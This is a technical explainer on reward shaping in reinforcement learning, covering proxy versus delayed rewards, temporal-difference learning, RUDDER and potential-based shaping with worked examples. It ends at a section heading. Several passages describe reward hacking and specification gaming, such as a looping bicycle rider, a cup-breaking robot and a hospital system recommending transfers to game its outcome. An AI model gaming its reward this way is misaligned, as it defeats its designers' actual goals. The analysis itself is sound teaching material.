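# Reward Shaping with Fast Proxy Signals and Delayed True Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

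## Fast signals, slow rewards and how reinforcement learning uses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In many practical problems, the outcome that matters comes late or rarely, while signals that only partly track it arrive quickly and often. Reward shaping, one of several ways to use these faster signals, is a long-established method that adds extra reward during training to speed up learning.

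Podcast recommendation at Spotify is a typical case. The system can register a click within seconds of showing someone a podcast, but the company cares more about whether that person keeps listening over the next two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off this seems to force between learning quickly from a signal that reflects the goal imperfectly and waiting weeks to learn from the goal itself. Clicks also differ systematically from later listening. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) reports that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stay with. A system that learns only from clicks will therefore promote some of the wrong shows, but one that learns only from completed two-month records has no data on a show released last week.

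The true reward is the measure of what the designer wants, in this case listening over two months. A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in that the designer trains the learner on instead. A fast signal is information that arrives soon after an action and partly predicts the true reward. A slow signal is information about the outcome itself, and it arrives long after the action. A click is a fast signal, but it becomes a proxy reward only when someone trains a learner to get more clicks.

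### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. In the podcast case, the state is what the system knows about a listener, including their history with each show. The action is a recommendation, and the reward is some measure of listening.

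A policy, written π(a | s), is the learner's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount keeps this sum finite when the task has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

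Three further quantities do most of the work, and all of them depend on the policy:

- The value V(s) is the return the learner can expect from state s if it follows the policy from there.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s first, and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state. Averaged over the policy's own choices, it comes to zero.

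In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and estimates values, which are predictions of future rewards. Much of the disagreement over fast signals is about whether a given signal should be treated as a reward or as a value.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

A simple example is a corridor, adapted from a one-dimensional grid that Murphy uses. States 0, 1 and 2 are in a row, followed by a goal. The learner can step left or right, and a step left from state 0 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

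The best policy is to step right every time, and we can find its values by working backwards. From state 2, the next step earns a reward of 1, so V(2) = 1. State 1 is one step further back, so V(1) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For state 0, V(0) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A step left from state 1 earns no reward and leads to state 0, so the action value of that step is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. The learner can therefore use the optimal values to choose the right direction in every state, even though the corridor gives a reward only once.

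The discount γ determines how much the optimal action values differ between right and left. With γ = 0, only the final step has any value, so a learner in state 0 or 1 has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1, the learner again has no reason to prefer either direction, because it can always turn round and reach the goal eventually, which gives every action in every state an optimal value of 1.

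A learner that starts without these values has to estimate them from experience. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for a state after each single step:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate for the current state. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose η = 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the learner walks straight to the goal. The first two steps produce errors of zero because they give no reward and lead to states whose estimates are also zero. The last step produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(2) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from state 1 to state 2 still gives no reward, but V(2) is now 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(1)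 rises to 0.225.

| | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After walk 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With this method, value spreads backwards from the goal by one state per walk, so a corridor of a hundred states needs a hundred successful walks before the estimate for state 0 changes. The learner could instead wait until the end of each walk and move every estimate towards the return that followed, which is Monte Carlo estimation. After one walk that gives 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. Monte Carlo looks plainly better in this corridor, but it is often less efficient in a noisy environment, because each return adds up many random events and the learner can't correct any estimate until the episode ends. Intermediate methods count several real rewards before using an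 estimate, and Murphy notes that they help to carry a rare final reward back through many earlier states.

### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

People describe many kinds of problems as having "sparse" or "delayed" rewards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confuses the two.

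One difficulty is delay in clock time. The corridor has almost none, since a computer can simulate a walk in an instant, but a two-month listening record takes two months to collect however fast the computer is. A Markov decision process measures time in steps rather than days, so its usual notation doesn't show this delay. Zhang and colleagues make it explicit by modelling recommendations in daily batches, where the number of batches is the number of days elapsed and the batch size is the number of decisions the system makes per day. Larger batches supply more data per day, but they don't make any 60-day result arrive sooner.

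The number of actions between cause and reward also matters. When a long run of actions ends in one reward, the learner has to work out which of them led to it, a problem called credit assignment. The clearest current cases are language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many turns, calling tools along the way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns, often with over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and a single reward for success or failure at the end. In one reported set-up for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The simplest training methods give every action in a run the same credit or blame, so if an early bad tool call ruins the run, dozens of sensible later actions are penalized equally.

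Pignatelli and colleagues divide these cases further. In some, the early action pays off only if the right later ones follow, as when the learner must pick up a key and then open a door with it. In others, little that happens after the early action matters, and the result just arrives late. Most existing methods struggle with the second kind because they use closeness in time as a rough guide to credit, and so reinforce whatever the learner was doing just before the reward. Podcast recommendation has elements of both. Maystre and colleagues ask whether the credit for a lasting listening habit belongs to the recommendation that introduced the show, to the later ones that brought it up again, or to the playlist that came before. The first recommendation may be worth little unless the later ones follow.

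The remaining difficulty is that the learner may hardly ever reach the reward. For example, if a lock opens only after ten correct left-or-right choices in a row, random play opens it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and every temporal-difference error is zero until the first success. This is a problem of exploration, the search for experience worth learning from. Credit assignment begins only once there is a success. In practice the two problems are hard to tell apart, because several common algorithms also struggle to learn from a handful of isolated successes.

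A reward can arrive late, follow a long series of actions, or be rare, and these three problems can occur separately. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent heart attacks makes one decision and waits years for the outcome. A coding agent may take a hundred actions and get its result within the hour. A combination lock takes seconds to try but almost never opens. A fast signal helps differently in each case. A blood pressure reading stands in for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A test that fails halfway through a coding task narrows down where things went wrong. A click after each correct choice gives the learner a realistic chance of opening the lock.

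### What a fast signal can be used for

Suppose a listener discovers a podcast on Monday and comes back on Tuesday. Suppose also that one in five new listeners comes back on the second day. Those who come back listen on 20 of the first 60 days on average, and the others on 5, so the overall average is 8. This listener will end up listening on 10 of the 60 days. The system can use Tuesday's visit in at least four ways.

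The learner can treat the visit as the reward. The recommendation then gets a reward of 1 for Tuesday, and the rest of the two months is ignored. Zhang and colleagues include a learner of this kind in their comparisons and call it "day-two proxy". Such a learner may find ways to raise the proxy that don't improve the true reward or even lower it, which is called reward hacking.

The learner can treat the visit as a shaping reward, a bonus added to the true reward. With a bonus of 3, the recommendation earns 10 + 3 = 13. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the term "reward shaping" for this additive case. The learner trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the extra signal, but people still judge its performance by R alone. This definition excludes replacing R altogether and redistributing the same reward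 over earlier steps.

The learner can use the visit to update a value estimate. Tuesday's visit then gives no reward itself, but it raises the forecast for this listener from 8 days to 20. Temporal-difference learning can use that increase to update the recommendation's estimated value on Tuesday instead of two months later. When the actual total of 10 days comes in, the learner uses it to correct the forecast.

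Alternatively, the system can treat the visit as evidence about an unknown quantity, such as how well a new show holds its audience. It then keeps a range of plausible answers as well as a best guess. The range barely changes after one listener's visit but narrows a good deal after visits from a thousand listeners. This approach differs from a value estimate partly in emphasis. Statisticians call an early measurement that helps to estimate a later outcome a surrogate, and Maystre and colleagues note that combining several surrogates into one index closely resembles fitting a value function. The uncertainty still matters, because the system uses it to choose which shows to try out further.

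Any of the four uses can involve over-crediting, which means giving the fast signal more weight than its link to the true reward justifies. A wrong forecast can be corrected once the real outcome is known, but a poorly chosen bonus stays in the training reward until the designer removes it.

### What a slow signal can be used for

Slow signals also have more than one use. The two-month record can be the objective that the learner tries to maximise. It can be a constraint, as when the system ranks shows by expected clicks but only includes shows whose long-term listening stays above some minimum. Or it can be a check, used only after training to find out whether the training worked. A company running a check would give the new system to a random half of its listeners and compare the two halves two months later.

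A check only requires comparing two whole systems, whereas an objective, in its most direct form, requires the much harder task of measuring how a single recommendation affects a person's next two months. Maystre and colleagues liken this to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a lifetime's health. They add that even comparing whole systems is not easy, because the effects of large and lasting changes to recommendations are often lost in the ordinary noise of user behaviour.

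The slow signal is usually a proxy too. Spotify's researchers write about long-term satisfaction, but they count days and minutes of listening, and a person can listen out of habit and get little from it. The count also stops at day 60. One of the measures that Zhang and colleagues use credits a recommendation only if the listener discovers the show directly through it, so it leaves out someone who sees the recommendation, remembers the title and searches for it a week later. "True reward" therefore means the best measure of the goal that the designer has, and a better one may exist that takes longer or costs more.

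Researchers have arrived at five main views of what to do with fast signals:

- Leave them out of the reward, and train the learner only on the true outcome.
- Pay them out as a shaping reward, but only in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.
- Use them as evidence, to predict the delayed reward before it arrives.
- Learn separate values over several time horizons, so that near and distant consequences each have their own estimate.
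- Let the learner pursue the fast signal, but only within limits that the true reward sets.

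## The case for rewarding only the true outcome

The simplest way to avoid over-crediting a fast signal is to leave it out of the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, recommend this in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They write that the reward should communicate what the designer wants the learner to achieve, and that it is "not the place" for prior knowledge about how to achieve it. A chess program should therefore be rewarded only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures earned reward, the program might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

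Designers can follow this advice and still use what they know about the task. Sutton and Barto suggest putting that knowledge in the initial policy or the initial value function, which affects where learning starts but doesn't change the goal. Suppose a chess program starts with value estimates that overrate captures. It will favor captures at first, but each game it loses that way lowers the estimates. Losing games would not correct a reward for captures, because the reward is fixed.

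DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, from 2016, is an example of this division. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, using a database of nearly 30 million moves. They then improved the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human moves.

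### No payment for half a task

The strongest argument for rewarding only the true outcome is that a half-finished task gets no reward. Suppose a robot has to put cups on a shelf, and it gets a reward of 1 for each cup it puts there and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, its expected return per cup is its success rate, so the policy with the highest expected return also shelves the most cups on average.

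Adding a bonus of 0.5 for lifting the cup changes which policy training favours. One policy grips so hard that it lifts every cup but breaks half of them before they reach the shelf, and it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 per cup. A gentler policy lifts only 60% of the cups but shelves every one it lifts, which earns 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Training now favours the policy that breaks cups. The damage can be much worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which even a slight reward for an intermediate state makes the learner stay there for good.

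The argument only works if the outcome reward describes the whole goal. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. The designer wanted a quick escape, but every escape earns 1 however long it takes. A reward of −1 for each step before the exit fixes this, because the total reward is then minus the number of steps taken.

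*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared that −1 rule with a "guiding" reward on a task where a simulated two-joint arm had to move its tip to a target. The guiding reward penalized the arm at every step for its distance from the target and added 1 for each step inside it. The arm learned faster and more steadily with the guiding reward. But after training, the arms trained with the −1 rule reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version of the task and about twice as fast in the hard one. In the hard version, they even collected more of the guiding reward than the arms trained on it. This is good evidence that quick early progress can be misleading, although the episodes also ended differently. Under the −1 rule, an episode ended only when the arm had almost stopped at the target, while episodes with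 the guiding reward ran for a fixed 1,000 steps.

### What it costs to wait for the outcome

However, a learner rewarded only for the true outcome may need an enormous number of attempts. The combination lock with ten left-or-right choices takes 1,024 random tries on average, and one with twenty would take about a million. The learner gets very little information from failures, because a run with nine correct choices gets the same 0 as a run with none.

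The problem remains when the learner has a fixed set of past attempts to study. Ren and Xie prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) that if an attempt counts only when every one of its H steps succeeds, any method may need on the order of 2ᴴ recorded attempts. If the outcome is instead a sum of contributions from the separate steps, the number of attempts needed grows with the fourth power of H. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues show in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) that a learner that gets a single "good" or "bad" label per episode can also learn efficiently, provided the labels follow a statistical model whose general form is known.

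Waiting for the true outcome also slows learning. A system that acts, waits 60 days for the outcome and then changes its policy gets about six rounds of feedback a year. If it enrols new listeners every day, results arrive daily after the first two months, but each result still reflects a decision the system made 60 days earlier.

### Moving the reward to the steps that earned it

Return redistribution is meant to reduce the first of these problems without changing the goal. The learner still gets the same total reward for each attempt, but gets parts of it earlier, at the steps that seem to have produced it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind.

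RUDDER first trains a second model, a neural network with memory, on completed attempts. The model processes the states and actions in order and, after each step, predicts the final return. The redistributed reward for a step is the change in the prediction. At the end of an attempt, the learner also gets a correction equal to the true return minus the total reward already given.

Suppose a learner has to pick up a key, cross a hall and open a door, and receives a reward of 1 for opening the door. The invented numbers below compare a successful attempt with one in which the learner loses the key.

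| Step | Success: prediction | Success: reward | Failure: prediction | Failure: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the room | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up the key | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Crosses the hall | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Opens the door, or loses the key | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Correction at the end | – | 0.1 | – | −0.1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

Picking up the key earns an immediate reward of 0.4 in both attempts, so the learner quickly discovers that this step matters. In the failed attempt, later steps subtract that 0.4, so the half-finished task still earns nothing overall.

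In the ideal case, the expected reward for each step equals the change in action value from the previous step, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the expected future reward is then zero at every step. The learner can therefore judge an action by averaging the rewards that arrive immediately after it, without passing value backwards one state at a time or averaging over everything that might happen later.

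The best policy stays the best even if the predictions are poor. The final correction gives every attempt the same total reward as before, so each policy keeps its expected return and the ranking of policies can't change. A bad predictor only slows learning, by adding misleading rewards that the correction has to cancel. This guarantee depends on the correction. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes RUDDER's rewards without it, and those rewards add up to the model's last prediction, which only approximates the true return.

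The proof also assumes no discounting (γ = 1) and that every attempt ends. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start, and moving it to the first step makes it worth nearly three times as much. With discounting, moving rewards can therefore change which policy is best, even if their sum stays the same. Even when the best policy doesn't change, the learner may not find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to the best policy is hard to prove because training can settle on a worse one.

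RUDDER's early results on small problems were impressive. In one experiment, the learner moves around a grid for 20 steps, but only its first two moves affect the reward. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned to choose the right pair far sooner than standard methods or several forms of potential-based shaping, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. But the researchers designed this task and two others to expose the weaknesses of the competing methods.

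The results on 52 Atari video games were closer. Compared with PPO, a standard method, the version with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. The researchers report large gains on four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where points arrive long after the player releases the ball. Such gains would be expected if redistribution helps with delay in particular. The researchers also warn that the extra model takes time to train, works poorly on very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

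Later researchers have mostly changed how they divide the return among steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several alternatives. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded return. Another splits the return equally among all the steps. A compromise between them fits the return using a random selection of steps. However, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that first fits the step rewards and then uses them to explore can get stuck where it gathers no useful data.

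Several methods from 2026 aim to identify more accurately what caused the outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares the learner's actions with what a baseline policy would have done, and rewards each action for its share of the difference. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) traces an outcome back through a chain of explanations and moves the reward to the events in that chain, without changing the total. Other methods apply redistribution to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) assigns reward to segments of reasoning, and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) assigns it to turns of a conversation.

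### Late rewards and rare rewards

*Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, November 2026) suggests, based on a mathematical analysis, that rarely reached rewards are a much bigger obstacle than late ones, whereas all this effort assumes that late rewards are a serious obstacle. The paper studies a learner that has to end up at a target. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses a sequence of M velocities, which add up to its final position. It receives a small penalty for effort and gets a large reward only if it finishes near the target. The reward is rare because few final positions earn it, and late because it depends on the whole sequence of moves.

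In the simplest version, the learner's starting error d is its initial distance from the target, measured in units of the target's effective size. That size includes the random variation in the learner's own movements, since a learner that varies more hits the target more often. When d is well above 1, training time is roughly proportional to

e^(d²/2) / d²

By this formula, starting at d = 6 instead of d = 4 makes training nearly 10,000 times longer. Training time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the learner has to find the target, but it doesn't depend on M, the number of moves before the reward. A late reward only adds a second phase, in which the learner already hits the target and gradually straightens its path.

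In practice, this means making success more frequent, whatever the delay. Vastola and Rajan show that if the learner explores more widely when it is far from the target and more narrowly as it approaches, training time grows with the cube of the starting distance instead of exponentially. In simulations by Vasan and colleagues, the number of times an untrained policy happened to hit the goal predicted how well it would learn, and they judged about 10 hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. They used this result to choose time limits for four real robots, which they then trained from camera images in two to three hours each.

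Vastola and Rajan's model doesn't show that delay is harmless in general. Its learner picks all its moves in advance, so no move changes the situation in which it chooses the next. The learner's policy is linear, with separate parameters for each time step. Vastola and Rajan say they don't expect the model to explain every environment.

Two technical assumptions matter even more. The analysis takes the limit of infinitely many episodes, which removes all noise from the learner's updates. Noise is much of what makes credit assignment hard, since a learner with limited episodes can't easily separate the effect of one move from the effects of the others. The analysis also raises the learning rate in proportion to M, the number of moves. Without that adjustment, training time would grow in proportion to M. These assumptions help explain why Arjona-Medina and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic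 conclusion about delay. They prove that temporal-difference learning can need exponentially many updates as the delay grows, but their proof is for a learner that estimates values, and Vastola and Rajan's learner does not.

Chen and colleagues show that delaying rewards can greatly increase the number of attempts a learner needs. They construct a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only the outcome needs exponentially many attempts as the number of relevant features grows. With a reward after each step, known methods need a number of attempts that grows only with the square of the number of features.

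The model also leaves out clock time. Its "learning time" measures how much training the learner does, and an episode counts the same whether it takes a second or 60 days. A podcast service could satisfy every assumption in the analysis and still wait two months for its first result. Return redistribution doesn't remove this wait, because its model learns from completed episodes.

### When the outcome isn't enough

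Rewarding only the true outcome fails most clearly when no attempt succeeds. If every return is zero, RUDDER's model learns to predict zero everywhere and has nothing to redistribute. Sutton and Barto suggest starting from a better policy, which human demonstrations can supply. Demonstrations greatly improved results in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DeepMind's early game-playing program DQN had done about as well as a random player. Changing the time limit or exploring more widely can also produce a few successes where there were none. But for a long task that nobody knows how to do, there may be no demonstration to copy and no realistic chance of a lucky success. The designer then needs an easier version of the task or some signal of partial progress.

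The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Suppose a hospital trains a system to recommend treatments, and counts patients as recovered if they don't return within 60 days. That includes patients who go to a different hospital, so the system can improve its record by recommending transfers for difficult patients. Leaving fast signals out of the reward doesn't prevent this. Return redistribution could even make the system learn to do it faster, because a good predictor would learn that transfers raise the recorded outcome, and the system would then be rewarded for them immediately.

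## The case for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

When a learner almost never succeeds by chance, one remedy is to add a bonus for moving towards the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used such a bonus to train a simulated rider to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but didn't penalize it for heading away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus on part of each circle and received no penalty on the rest.

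The same fault is easy to reproduce in the corridor with states 0, 1 and 2. Suppose every step to the right earns a bonus of 0.5, and a step to the left costs nothing. With γ = 0.9, a learner that walks straight from state 0 to the goal gets

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1) ≈ 2.17

A learner that steps back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever gets the bonus on every other step:

0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63

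The agent therefore earns more by looping than by finishing. It earns even more, about 2.87, by walking to state 1 first and then looping between states 1 and 2, so the best policy for this reward is to turn back one step short of the goal.

A bonus below about 0.27 would avoid the problem by making finishing the best policy again. But the safe limit depends on the details of the task, and with γ = 0.99 it drops to about 0.02. To choose a safe bonus, a designer would have to know a lot about the solution, and with that knowledge might not need a bonus.

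### Charging for steps backwards

A better approach is to take the bonus back when the learner loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to the true reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. This holds for any potentials the designer chooses, including badly mistaken ones. The method's main attraction is that people can use rough guesses about progress without first checking that the guesses are right.

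In the podcast example, suppose the potential is the 60-day listening forecast and there is no discounting. When a new listener comes back on the second day, the forecast rises from 8 days to 20, and the recommendation receives a shaping reward of 12. After 60 days, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts 20, and the listener's 10 days of listening add a true reward of 10. The total is 12 − 20 + 10 = 2, which is the true outcome minus the original forecast of 8. A listener who also listens on 10 days but doesn't come back on the second day gives the same total. A recommendation therefore can't gain by attracting second-day visits that don't increase listening over the 60 days.

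The general argument works the same way. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the learner can't change because it depends only on the starting state.

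Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn some shaping reward, although it is sometimes said that it can't. Suppose state 0 has a potential of −1. A two-step loop back to state 0 then earns 0.81 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.19. But the total discounted shaping reward from state 0 is 1 for every policy. A learner that loops forever gradually collects the same total as one that finishes, but only the one that finishes also gets the true reward.

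Ng and colleagues prove the result through action values. The best action values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

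Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for a task with reward R + F, and its solution is Q* − Φ. The best action values in the shaped task are therefore

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy in that state by this amount, so the guarantee covers nearly optimal policies too. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original one.

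### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. Bahrpeyma takes this to mean that no other form is safe for all possible effects of the learner's actions. People sometimes read the result more broadly, to mean that every other bonus does harm.

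A bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, for instance, isn't a difference in potentials, but it is harmless in the corridor. Now suppose the door to the goal sticks, so that a step from state 2 succeeds only once in 20 tries. A failed try earns no bonus and leaves the learner in state 2. Trying the door until it opens is worth about 0.38, while looping between states 2 and 1 is worth about 0.47, so the bonus now keeps the learner away from the goal.

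Designers who know the environment's transition probabilities can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes reward changes that keep the expected reward of each action the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtract 1 for reaching the other. But if the probabilities are actually 70% and 30%, this change raises or lowers the action's expected reward by 0.4. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk because the proof that it preserves the best policy doesn't use the probabilities.

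### The corridor with a good potential

The potential works best when it equals the value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, that means Φ(0) = 0.81, Φ(1) = 0.9, Φ(2) = 1 and Φ(goal) = 0. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from the flat bonus of 0.5.

| Step | True reward | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
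| 2 to the goal | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left from 0 (stays in 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |

Every correct step now earns 0, and every wrong step earns an immediate negative reward. For example, stepping back from state 1 to state 0 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, which is the advantage of that step under the true reward. The immediate reward is enough to tell a good step from a bad one, even in a corridor of a hundred states, so the learner no longer has to wait for value to spread back from the goal.

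Anyone who knew these values would already know the solution, so Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate. They tested one in a grid where the learner started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Learning was faster with this estimate, or with only half of it, than without shaping.

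In another version, the learner had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was based on the assumption that each of the five stages would take an equal share of the total time t. After n stages, the potential was −(4.5 − n)t/5, so each flag raised it by a fifth of t. If the learner could put a flag back, the potential would fall by the same amount.

### Shaping as a starting guess

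Sutton and Barto advised putting prior knowledge in the initial value function rather than in the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for many learners, shaping by potentials has the same effect as adding those potentials to the initial Q-values.

The proof compares two learners that use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning for action values. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the true reward. Suppose both have had the same experience so far and have changed each estimate by the same amount, Δ(s, a). After the next step, the shaped learner's error is

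r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The error of the learner with the higher starting values is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are then identical. Both learners therefore make the same update, and the same argument applies to every later step. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between action values, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically.

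In the corridor, a shaped learner whose estimates start at zero gets a reward of −0.171 when it steps back from state 1, so its error is −0.171. An unshaped learner that starts with the correct state values has a value of 0.9 for state 1. When it takes the same step, it gets no reward and arrives in a state worth 0.81, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171.

Wiewiora concludes that in problems with few enough states to list, designers might as well set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful when a neural network or another approximation estimates the values, because it is hard to give a network a chosen starting value in every state.

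The equivalence also explains why shaping gives limited help. A fixed potential supplies a starting guess, which later experience gradually overwrites, and a bad guess can slow learning greatly. In tasks where the learner has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long, because the learner keeps choosing actions it has already tried. Optimistic values make it try everything, and in environments without randomness the search time then grows only polynomially. The proof of invariance does not cover learning speed, and critics object that a method can preserve the best policy without improving the learned one.

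Even perfect potentials don't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the optimal state values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid. Every correct action then earned 0 and every wrong one earned less. When all action values started at 1, every action turned out worse than its estimate, so the learner had to try each of them repeatedly. When they all started at −1, even wrong actions turned out better than their estimates, so the learner kept repeating the first ones it found. Neither version learned the task within 100,000 steps. With action values starting at 0, the learner succeeded quickly but took a long time to become stable, and slightly pessimistic starting values fixed that.

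### Where the episode ends and when the potential changes

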